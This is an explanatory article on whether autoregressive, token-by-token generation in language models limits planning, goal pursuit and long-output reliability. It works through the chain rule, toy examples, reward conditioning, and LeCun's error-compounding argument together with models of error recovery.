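# Autoregressive factorization and whether token-by-token generation limits coherent behavior

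## What does it mean to write text one token at a time?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use those probabilities to write one short unit of text, called a token, at a time. They add each token to the text so far and use the result to produce the next one, a procedure called autoregressive generation. Some prominent researchers have concluded from this procedure that the models cannot plan what they write, see a long project through or pursue a goal. Defenders reply that the chain rule of probability can express any distribution over whole texts as a series of next-token predictions. The two sides disagree mainly about how much follows from that rule.

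### Tokens, texts and conditional probability

A token is usually a word or a part of a word. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates byte-pair encoding, the common way of choosing tokens, on the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with e gives "ede". The string has gone from eight symbols to three, but the alphabet has grown. On a large body of English text, the same procedure expands an alphabet of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

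A probability distribution over sequences gives every possible text a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Nobody could write such a distribution out as a list: ten thousand tokens make 10⁴⁰⁰ different texts of only a hundred tokens each. Conditional probability offers a way to describe the distribution piece by piece. The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability in which B holds as well:

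P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If 60 of 100 texts begin with "dogs", and 45 of those 60 continue with "bark", the probability of "bark" given "dogs" is 45/60, or 0.75. A language model conditions each prediction on the prefix, which is all the tokens before the one being predicted, including whatever the user typed. The probabilities of each possible next token given the prefix are called the next-token conditionals.

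### The chain rule

Consider a text of three tokens, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and write P(x₁, x₂) for the total probability of all texts that begin with x₁ and x₂. By the definition above,

P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₁, x₂) / P(x₁)

P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = P(x₁, x₂, x₃) / P(x₁, x₂)

Multiplying these two conditionals by the probability of the first token gives

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × [P(x₁, x₂) / P(x₁)] × [P(x₁, x₂, x₃) / P(x₁, x₂)]

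Each denominator on the right cancels the numerator before it, leaving only P(x₁, x₂, x₃). The probability of the whole text therefore equals the product of its conditional next-token probabilities.

Longer texts need no new idea. Suppose the rule holds for texts of n−1 tokens. Splitting off the last token of a text of n tokens gives

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and the first factor on the right is already a product of next-token conditionals. So the rule holds for n tokens too, and by repetition for any length:

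P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This product is the autoregressive factorization. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out, the identity is exact and adds no modelling assumption, and it holds for any fixed ordering of the variables, not only reading order. It has a small gap, because the conditionals after a prefix with probability zero would require dividing by zero and are therefore undefined. The true distribution therefore does not determine what should follow such a prefix.

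Texts also differ in length, so the vocabulary usually includes a special end-of-sequence token. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes this setup formally. The model assigns a probability to ending the text just as it does to any other token, so a single factorization covers texts of different lengths.

### A language of four sentences

Suppose a language has only four sentences: "dogs bark" with probability 0.45, "dogs sleep" with 0.15, "cats sleep" with 0.30 and "cats purr" with 0.10. Each word is one token, so every sentence is two tokens long.

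Two of the four sentences begin with "dogs", so the first word is "dogs" with probability 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 and "cats" with probability 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. After "dogs", the word "bark" has probability 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and "sleep" has 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. After "cats", "sleep" has 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and "purr" has 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Multiplying back recovers the original numbers:

| Sentence | Stated probability | First word | Second word, given the first | Product |
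|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs bark | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| dogs sleep | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| cats sleep | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| cats purr | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Two machines could generate these four sentences. One picks a whole sentence at random according to the stated probabilities. The other picks a first word using the 0.60 and 0.40, then picks a second word using the probabilities conditional on the first. In a thousand runs, the word-by-word machine begins with "dogs" about 600 times and continues with "bark" in about three quarters of those, or 450 runs. The whole-sentence machine also writes "dogs bark" about 450 times in a thousand. The same holds for the other three sentences, so you couldn't tell from any amount of output which machine produced it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state more generally that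 for every distribution over sequences there is a next-token predictor whose token-by-token samples follow that same distribution.

The equivalence holds only if the machine chooses the second word based on the first. If it instead chose the second word by overall frequency, which is 0.45 for "bark", 0.45 for "sleep" and 0.10 for "purr", it would write "cats bark" with probability 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 and "dogs purr" with probability 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. Together, these sentences, which are not in the language, would make up 24% of its output.

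In the example, the 0.60 probability of "dogs" as the first word is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that begin with "dogs". The exact probability of the first word therefore depends on every possible continuation, even though the machine hasn't written any of them yet. The sum is easy to compute for four sentences, but nobody could compute it for 10⁴⁰⁰ texts by going through them one by one.

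The match between the two machines also depends on the decoding rule, the procedure that uses the conditionals to choose each token. They match because the word-by-word machine samples from the unaltered conditionals. If it always took the most likely word instead, it would write "dogs bark" every time. Many deployed systems alter the conditionals before sampling, for instance by discarding unlikely tokens, so their output follows a somewhat different distribution from the one the model defines.

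### Three things called "next-token prediction"

"Writing text one token at a time" can refer to a way of writing down a probability distribution, a method of training, or a way of producing output. People often conflate these three when they argue about language models, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

The chain rule lets us write any distribution over texts as a product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, whatever process produced the texts. Modelling begins when a neural network supplies these probabilities. The network takes in a prefix and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, using the same parameters at every position. Since its probabilities add up to 1 at each step, their products define a proper distribution over whole texts. Whether that distribution resembles human writing depends on training.

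The standard training method is teacher forcing, which *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes as predicting each component of an observed example from the observed components before it. Suppose the training text is "cats purr" and the model gives "cats" a probability of 0.5. The penalty for that token is −log 0.5. Training then supplies "cats" as the prefix, even if the model would have generated "dogs". If the model gives "purr" a probability of 0.1 after that prefix, the second penalty is −log 0.1. The two penalties add up to −log 0.05, and 0.05 is the probability the model gives the whole sentence.

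In general, scoring each token in turn and scoring the whole text give the model the same target. Baptista and colleagues start from a standard measure of how far the model's distribution over whole sequences lies from the true one, and show that it splits exactly into a sum of next-token terms. If the network can represent the true next-token distributions, a model that has them achieves the best possible score. It is therefore misleading to describe teacher forcing as rewarding only short-range fit. However, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks, a model trained with teacher forcing fails to learn these distributions.

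After teacher forcing, developers commonly train current models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and a reward function scores each answer as a whole. Baptista and colleagues note that reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text during training, while teacher forcing never does.

Autoregressive generation is the loop that runs when someone uses the model. The model computes the probability of each possible next token given the prefix, and the decoding rule selects one and adds it to the prefix. This repeats until the end-of-sequence symbol appears. If the model writes "cats" where "dogs" would have been right, it must continue from "cats", because the basic loop has no way to delete a word. Yann LeCun argues that small errors in this loop multiply until long answers fail.

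### What the model has at each step

At each step the model can use the whole prefix, up to a maximum length called the context length. Baptista and colleagues give a context length of 4,096 tokens for Meta's LLaMA-2, which is several pages of text, and up to 128,000 for later Llama models. Once a text exceeds the context length, the earliest tokens are dropped from the input, so the model's conditional probabilities only approximate those in the chain rule.

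Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, plays the models down because of this dependence on earlier tokens. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls them "n-gram models on steroids" and counts GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3001-gram model. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it, traditionally by looking up how often each continuation occurred in a body of text. The label fits the models' inputs and outputs but is a poor guide to how they get from one to the other. Almost every 3,000-token prefix is new, so there is no count to look up and the network has to compute its answer from the prefix. We can't infer from the label what that computation can or cannot include.

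Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. At each layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in the prefix. For the newest token, it also computes a third list, called a query. It compares the query with every key, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values. The prediction of the next token can therefore use information from anywhere in the prefix.

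In text-generating transformers, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache. After processing a thousand-token prefix, the model computes keys and values only for the one new token and reads the rest from the cache. This saves a great deal of time but adds no information that the prefix does not already determine, since the model could process the prefix again and get the same numbers, apart from rounding.

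The same is true of recurrent neural networks, an older design. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) describes a set of stored values that acts as the network's working memory, so that it can continue without rereading the earlier text. Those values are also computed from the prefix. Neither design, in its standard form, has private state, meaning information carried from one token to the next that cannot be recomputed from the prefix. The decoding rule adds a new random choice at each step, but the chosen token becomes part of the prefix.

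When the model predicts the next token, it reuses the keys and values computed at earlier positions, which may encode information that appears nowhere in the text. A forum post, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, describes the model as a function from recent tokens to next-token probabilities, in which any concepts or strategies are "cleared at each step". That is right in that the prefix determines everything that carries over between steps, but wrong if it suggests that each token starts from scratch.

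### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that producing one token at a time rules out plans, long projects and goals, so one clear counterexample would defeat it. The weak form is that producing one token at a time makes these things harder or less reliable. No single success or failure could settle the weak form, because it depends on how often systems fail, at which tasks, and whether the one-token format causes the failures.

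LeCun (2024) argued for the strong form in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, saying that autoregressive models "can't plan their answer". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also hold that such models cannot plan by themselves, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue for a version of the weak form that concerns training rather than output, and some of the 2023 criticisms of GPT-4 also fall under the weak form.

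The critics themselves distinguish the two forms less clearly. LeCun headed one slide "no planning!" but in a later one credited the same models with "limited planning". The critics' reasons also differ. Kambhampati and colleagues argue partly from computing time: in their view, a system that spends the same time on every token, however hard the question, cannot be reasoning in a principled way. LeCun makes a similar point about the fixed number of computational steps, but he also objects that the models lack a world model, an internal way to predict the results of an action. He was still making that objection in 2026, in a talk reported by Brown University (2026), where he tied planning to world models and treated the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. Lacking a world model would be a serious defect, but it is not a consequence of writing one token at a time, since a system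 with a world model could still produce its answers token by token.

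## What does the chain rule show about plans and goals?

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, explaining ChatGPT in a video, said that it writes its essays one word at a time and that as it does so "it doesn't have a global plan about what's going to happen". Bill Benzon quoted the remark in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He objected that the stories he got from ChatGPT kept following the same five-part course, from an opening situation through a disturbance to a final celebration. One commenter replied with the chain rule, which in their view almost fully explains why the output looks as if it had been written with the whole text in mind. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

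1. Take any planner that produces text, such as a novelist who works out the ending first. The texts this planner might produce have some probability distribution.
2. By the chain rule, that distribution equals a product of next-token conditionals.
3. A system that samples each token from those conditionals produces every text with the same probability as the planner does.
4. Producing one token at a time therefore cannot, by itself, rule out behaving exactly as a planner behaves.

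The chain rule also applies to a planner that always writes the same text. The distribution gives that text probability 1, and each conditional gives probability 1 to the text's next token and 0 to all others.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, outputs one move at a time, just as a language model outputs one token at a time. It still looks ahead, because it chooses each move by searching through ways the game might continue. A commenter in the same thread added that AlphaGo would play just as well from a position someone else had set up, so it doesn't need to carry a plan from one move to the next.

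### A writer with two plans

Suppose someone is about to reply to a job offer. She is equally likely to accept (plan A) or decline (plan B), and she decides before writing anything. An acceptance begins with "Great" with probability 0.8, and a refusal does with probability 0.2. After "Great", the next word is "news" with probability 0.9 in an acceptance and 0.1 in a refusal. Otherwise it is "offer".

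A reader who doesn't know her decision can still work out the probability of each word. The first is "Great" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Acceptances account for 0.4 of that 0.5, so after one word the probability of plan A has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. The conditional for the second word is an average over the two plans with these new weights:

P("news" | "Great") = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

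Once "news" appears, the probability of plan A is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. If "offer" appears instead, it falls back to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. In general,

P(next token | prefix) = sum over plans of P(plan | prefix) × P(next token | prefix, plan)

A machine that samples from these averages writes "Great news" with probability 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37. The writer accepts and writes this with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and declines and writes it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, which also adds up to 0.37. The machine has no separate variable for the decision, yet its letters are as coherent as hers because each word changes the weights for the words that follow. The odds in favour of plan A go from 1:1 to 4:1 after the first word and 36:1 after the second, and a third word that favoured plan A as strongly as the second would bring them to 324:1.

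Another commenter in Benzon's thread objected that the model has to build any plan from scratch at every token, so the plan "could well change dramatically" from one token to the next. If the writer in the example forgot her decision after every word, she would have to reread the page and draw a plan again using the probabilities above. After "Great" she would draw plan A with probability 0.8, so she would write "news" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, as before. Her letters would have the same distribution as those of a writer who decided once and remembered. After "Great news" she would draw plan B about 3% of the time, which is also the share of letters beginning "Great news" that are refusals when the writer remembers her plan.

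This depends on the weights being right. If she ignored what was already on the page and drew each plan with probability 0.5 every time, her letters would switch between accepting and declining.

### Answering questions about a number nobody has picked

The writer in the example makes up her mind before the first word, but a system that samples from averages never has to. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference with the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot in the same role doesn't commit to an object, and each answer it gives narrows the set of objects that would fit. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) extends the idea to the characters a chatbot plays, describing the model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters instead of one fixed role.

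In a version from Benzon's thread, the user asks ChatGPT to think of a number from 1 to 100, say "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The commenter who proposed this believed that ChatGPT has not chosen a number when it says "Ready". Even if that is right, the system could answer with the same probabilities as a person who picks a number at random. Such a person says yes to "Is it above 50?" half the time. After a yes, 50 numbers remain and 10 of them are above 90, so the person says yes to "Is it above 90?" with probability 0.2. A system that matches these probabilities never contradicts itself, because an answer that fits none of the remaining numbers has probability 0. A questioner could not tell the system from the person, even after a thousand separate games.

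A questioner who could return to the moment after "Ready" and ask something different would do better. The person would still have the same number in mind, while the system might end up with another one. The commenter noted that a careful version of this test requires copying the system's exact state, but users can run a rough version in any chat interface that lets them go back and regenerate a reply. The test would detect the lack of private state but not any incoherence within a conversation, since each branch on its own could have come from a player with a number in mind. Whether a real chatbot gets the probabilities right is a separate question, and another commenter doubted that ChatGPT could be relied on to answer consistently.

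### Conditioning on success

A goal, like a plan, links early words to something that comes later. Suppose a model writes funding applications and is equally likely to use either of two openings. Applications with the first opening succeed 90% of the time, and those with the second succeed 10% of the time. Out of 100 applications, 50 begin each way, so 45 of the first kind succeed and 5 of the second. A system that imitated only these 50 successful applications would use the first opening 90% of the time, even though the original model used it half the time.

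The same calculation works at any point in a text:

P(token | prefix, success) = P(token | prefix) × P(success | prefix, token) / P(success | prefix)

In words, the new probability is the base probability times the chance of success after the token, divided by the chance of success before it. Here that is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9. The chance of success after the token averages over all possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities, so the new probability of the next token depends on what might come after it.

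If we apply the formula to each token in turn and multiply the results, the success terms cancel as the denominators do in the chain rule. When the finished text determines whether it succeeds, the product is 0 for a text that fails, and for any other text it is the original probability of the whole text divided by the overall chance of success. A system that follows the formula therefore never produces a text that fails.

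Reinforcement learning pushes a model in this direction. A commenter in Benzon's thread imagined a model that starts a story with "Once" 10% of the time and with "Happy" 5% of the time. Stories that start with "Once" turn out well and earn a high reward. After "Happy", the model tries to imitate Tolstoy and does it badly. Over many rounds of training, "Once" might rise to 90% and "Happy" fall to 1%. The figures are invented, but rewarding the finished story does change the probability of its first word.

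Conditioning on success can differ from choosing the best action. If the tokens still to come decide the outcome, the second opening does no harm, because the conditioned system will then write one of the rare successful applications that begin that way. But suppose that after the opening, the outcome depends only on the reader's mood. The conditioned system then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while a system that always used the first opening would succeed with probability 0.9. The system that always uses the first opening also has next-token conditionals, which give that opening probability 1.

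### Graded rewards

Most goals allow for degrees of success. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case. Each complete text gets a reward R, and its probability under the starting model is multiplied by e^R, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. The result is an energy-based model, which means a model defined by a score for the whole text. This distribution is also the exact solution to the usual reinforcement-learning problem for language models, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

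The next-token version looks like the formula for success. Write W(prefix) for the average of e^R over all the ways in which the base model might finish the prefix. Then

new P(token | prefix) = P(token | prefix) × W(prefix, token) / W(prefix)

If e^R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, W is simply the chance of success, and the earlier formula returns.

Suppose the two openings are again equally likely. Half the texts with the first opening have a reward of 2 and the other half have 0, while every text with the second opening has a reward of 1. The average reward is 1 after either opening, but the average of e^R is (7.39 + 1)/2, or about 4.19, after the first and 2.72 after the second. The first opening's probability therefore rises from 0.5 to 4.19/(4.19 + 2.72), or about 0.61. It rises because the first opening can lead to a reward of 2, and the probabilities of later tokens will also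 shift towards that outcome, raising its probability after the first opening from 0.5 to about 0.88.

Blondel and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, write the same relation in logarithms:

q(prefix, token) = r(prefix, token) + V(prefix with the token added)

Here q is the score from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and r is the reward for that token alone. V, the soft value, is the logarithm of the sum of e^q over the possible next tokens, and it takes into account everything that might follow. The end-of-sequence token has no V, so the calculation can start at the end of each text and work backwards. Reinforcement-learning researchers already knew this relation as the soft Bellman equation. The paper derives it from the chain rule and shows that each set of rewards corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores, and vice versa.

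Cao and Vempala use a similar construction in a proof. They start from a test that flags faulty stretches of k tokens, lower the probability of each flagged stretch by a fixed factor, and rescale. They then add up the new probabilities of all the stretches that begin with a given token. The sum is that token's new probability, which therefore reflects the test on k tokens.

These results bear on the proposal, favoured by critics of autoregressive models, to replace token-by-token modelling with energy-based models. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) mentions this option, citing LeCun's 2007 work on energy-based models, and notes that one could later train an autoregressive model to reproduce the energy-based one. It calls this "compiling system 2 into system 1", meaning that slow deliberation becomes fast habit. Blondel and colleagues show that an exact autoregressive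 copy exists in principle. They also trained both kinds of model on very small artificial languages, where they could compute every probability, and found that the two reached the same minimum error. This supports the mathematics but is little evidence about models of a realistic size.

### Agents that act and receive replies

A model that books flights or edits code does not write its whole text alone. It writes something, a website or a program responds, and the response joins the prefix. Call the model's actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and the responses o₁, o₂ and so on. The chain rule then separates the probability of an exchange into two groups of factors:

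P(a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …) = [P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, o₁) × …] × [P(o₁ | a₁) × P(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) × …]

The first bracket describes the agent, and the second describes its surroundings. The first is what reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy, the probability of each next action given the history so far. Any agent whose behaviour has probabilities has a policy, however it makes its decisions. If another system with the same policy replaces the agent, the second bracket stays the same, and so does the probability of every possible exchange. But the two policies have to agree after every history that the surroundings could produce. A copy that matches the agent only on the histories that came up in one setting may behave differently in another.

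Language models fit this description. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) described autoregressive models as policies whose actions are symbols and whose states are prefixes. An action in the ordinary sense, such as issuing a refund, usually takes many tokens, and several strings may have the same effect. If exactly two strings issue the refund, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the agent issues it with probability 0.5. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that choosing among complete strings is equivalent to choosing among actions, provided that all the strings for an action bring the same reward and consequences. The equivalence can fail if, for instance, the reward also depends on the wording.

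In 1953, the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved a version of the equivalence in game theory. He compared a player who randomly chooses a complete plan before the game starts with one who randomly chooses each move when the time comes. For any player of the first kind, there is a player of the second kind who produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, as long as the players remember their own moves and what they knew when they made them. To see why memory is needed, suppose a player wants to go left twice or right twice, with equal chance. A player who remembers the first move can toss a coin once and then repeat that move, but a player who has forgotten it will match it only half the time. A language model's prefix serves as this memory, so the guarantee no longer holds once the early part of an exchange doesn't fit in the context.

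People also produce words one at a time. *next token prediction is a misleading term*, another LessWrong post, compares a language model to a spy who drives through a foreign city and wants to pass for a local. Every journey consists of single turns, but most drivers are going somewhere, so a convincing spy has to choose turns that make sense as parts of a route. The post adds that the spy could secretly pick a destination at random, which a language model cannot do. This is correct, but the job offer example shows that the model could still produce the same routes by weighting each turn by how likely each destination is, given the turns so far.

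*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog post, argues that human brains also learn largely by predicting what their senses will deliver next, and that nobody takes this to show that people cannot think. This comparison relies on predictive coding, a theory of the brain that may be wrong or incomplete. The argument from the chain rule relies only on the fact that people speak in sequence, though it doesn't show that a model arrives at its words the way people do.

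### How far the argument reaches

The argument defeats the strong form of the claim when that claim rests only on the output format, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model plans. The output of a monkey at a typewriter also factorizes into next-token conditionals. A planner's conditionals differ in the probabilities they assign, which the chain rule doesn't determine.

Matching a planner's behaviour also does not show what goes on inside the system. Some participants in Benzon's thread thought that a system which behaves as if it had a global plan has all that matters, while others held that a series of sensible steps does not show that anything formed a plan. The chain rule can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns only the probabilities of outputs. Similarly, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* describes a set of possible characters without claiming that the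 model represents any of them internally. Finding out whether it does requires evidence from inside the model.

The equivalence also assumes that the conditionals are exactly right, but a trained model's conditionals are only approximate. Blondel and colleagues show that if no next-token score is off by more than ε, the divergence between the model's distribution over texts of up to T tokens and the ideal one is at most 2Tε. The whole distribution therefore stays close to the ideal when the score errors are small, but the guarantee weakens as texts get longer.

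Computation is a more serious gap. The formula for success includes the chance of success after each token, and calculating that chance may be the whole difficulty of the task. A perfect chess player only has to choose the move with the best prospects each turn, but chess is hard because those prospects are hard to work out. Blondel and colleagues prove their exact result for functions that can take any value at every prefix, like a table with a separate entry for each one. Their recursion for converting rewards into next-token scores takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text. A real network has to estimate the same quantities with limited computation per token, so the argument does not refute Kambhampati's objection about computing time or LeCun's about the fixed number of steps.

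A set of correct conditionals may exist without any training method finding it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the whole argument the "chain-rule-of-probability defense" and accept it for any predictor with enough context, memory and computing power. They object that it concerns only what an autoregressive system can express, not whether training teaches a model to plan.

Blondel and colleagues respond that the best possible solution under teacher forcing does look ahead, since its scores include the soft value of everything that might follow. In their view, the difficulty is in reaching that solution, not in the training objective. They also concede that the network must both judge the immediate token and estimate the value of all possible futures, using only what came before. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that the right next-token predictor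 exists. Whichever part of the process is at fault, a solution that training cannot reach in practice does not help the model.

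## Do small errors add up until long outputs fail?

A trained model's next-token probabilities are only approximately right, so it sometimes writes a token that takes the text away from a correct answer. Yann LeCun argues that these errors accumulate until long answers are almost certain to fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) dates his slide making this argument to a debate at New York University in March 2023. LeCun showed a version of the slide in his Harvard lecture a year later.

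The slide pictures every possible text as a path through a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the model outside the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token is e = 0.01, the probability of generating 200 tokens without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

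If e is 0.01, the chance of success falls to one half at about 69 tokens, and halving e only doubles that length. Sinha and colleagues interpret the same formula more hopefully, because small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly extend the length a model can handle. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends the half-success length from 69 steps to 693, and raising it to 99.99% extends it tenfold again. The formula puts no limit on how low the error rate can go. To finish 100,000 tokens half the time, a model would need an error rate of about 7 in a million.

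### What has to hold for the formula to apply

LeCun said in an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* that the formula requires errors to be independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he had added this condition to the slide by September 2025, when he presented it again at New York University.

The success rate depends heavily on whether the error rate is the same for every question. Suppose a model never errs on half of the questions it gets and errs on 2% of tokens when answering the other half, for an average error rate of 1%. With 200-token answers, it gets all of the easy questions and about 2% of the hard ones right, so its overall success rate is 51%. If it erred on 1% of tokens for every question, its success rate would be 13%. LeCun's remarks on fine-tuning suggest that real error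 rates do vary between questions. He said that training on the questions people commonly ask might cover 80% of what they ask, which leaves an enormous number of other prompts. That is a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar prompts, whatever the length of the answer.

The formula also uses the same error rate for every token. In practice, a model almost never gets the second half of a long word wrong, but its choice of method may determine whether a proof succeeds. If an essay's success depends on five decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, it succeeds about 95% of the time whether it runs to 200 tokens or 2,000. Longer texts are more likely to fail only if they contain more risky choices.

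The number of correct answers also matters. Each digit of a product has only one correct value, but a story about a dog can continue in thousands of acceptable ways, and few tokens would rule out all of them.

Leaving that set can also mean two different things. Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes 398, notices the mistake and ends with the correct answer, 408. If the set includes every text that ends with the right result, this text never left it. Leaving the set is then final by definition, but e is much smaller than the rate of ordinary mistakes. If the set includes only texts without any mistake, e is the ordinary mistake rate, but a text outside the set can still reach the right answer. The argument assumes that leaving the set is final and that e is the ordinary mistake rate, but neither definition makes both true.

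A commenter on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* stated the argument in terms of probabilities instead of mistakes. If a model's next-token probabilities differ even slightly from those of human writers, its long texts become exponentially less probable as human writing than typical human texts of the same length. This is true, but harmless differences have much the same effect. If one writer chooses "big" over "large" 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, then after a thousand such choices the first writer's text is typically some 500 million times less probable under the second writer's habits than under the first's. Both writers' texts still make perfect sense. The post's author similarly replied that we want the model's text to make sense rather than match what a particular human would have written. The commenter still worried that a model might do worse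 when its prefix no longer resembles its training data, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Getting back on track

The simplest way to allow for recovery is to give the model two states, on track and off track. At each token, a model that is on track goes off with probability 0.01, and a model that is off track gets back with probability 0.1. If p is the chance of being on track now, the chance after the next token is

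0.99 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.89 × p

A model that starts on track has a 94% chance of being on track after 10 tokens and 91% after 50. The chance then stays at about 91% however long the text gets, because the equation leaves p unchanged at 0.1/0.11, or 0.909. In general, the chance settles at r/(r + e), where r is the recovery rate. Over 200 tokens, the model has an 87% chance of making at least one error but a 91% chance of being on track at the end.

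Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes this kind of two-state model for systems that include a verifier. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a step, such as the type-checker of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. When it rejects a step, the system can go back and try again. Miranda suggests measuring success at different lengths and checking whether the two-state model or (1 − e)ⁿ fits better, but gives no results.

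The success rate would depend heavily on how reliably the verifier catches errors. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of being wrong. With a perfect verifier and up to three attempts per step, a step fails only if all three attempts are wrong, which happens one time in a million, so the whole proof succeeds 99.98% of the time. If the verifier accepts one in ten wrong steps, about 0.1% of the steps in the proof will be wrong and the success rate drops to 82%.

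The no-recovery formula suits tasks in which the first mistake means failure. An agent that sends money to the wrong account may have no way to get it back. A language model that has to give the result of a long calculation without intermediate steps can't revise a digit once it has written it. The two-state model better fits code that a language model can run and repair, proofs that it can check, and answers that follow a chain of thought, where it can correct an error before the reader sees the final version. Many tasks fall in between, such as writing a novel, where the writer can fix a contradiction only after noticing it.

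Another commenter on *Contra LeCun* thought chain of thought was enough to refute the argument, since a model can write a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. This shows that the chance of a correct answer need not fall with every token. It doesn't show how often models recover, which strongly affects the result in the two-state model. If the recovery rate r falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of time on track falls from 91% to 50%.

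### Several attempts at each step

A system without a verifier can still reduce errors by making several attempts at each step and going with the majority. Take the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. A system that gets each move wrong 1% of the time has essentially no chance of completing it. If the system makes seven independent attempts at every move, a majority of them will be wrong about 3.4 times in ten million, and the whole solution will be correct about 70% of the time. With nine attempts, the solution will be correct about 99% of the time.

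These numbers assume that the attempts fail independently. If the model consistently misreads a particular position, all nine votes will share the error. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting with Google's Gemma3 12B on a simpler task, adding up numbers. Its parallel answers used as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would have. Voting improved accuracy only marginally, far less than chain of thought did, which suggests that many of the errors were consistent or that the model needed to work through the steps to get the answer.

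### When errors breed errors

In the two-state model, a system's chance of recovery doesn't depend on how many mistakes it has already made. This may be too optimistic, because a language model's mistakes become part of the prefix it uses to predict the next token. If earlier answers in a conversation are wrong, a good prediction of the next answer might be another wrong one.

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models answered without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models, which had 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B,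 had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline didn't simply come from carrying old errors forward. It could have come from the length of the prefix alone or from the mistakes in it.

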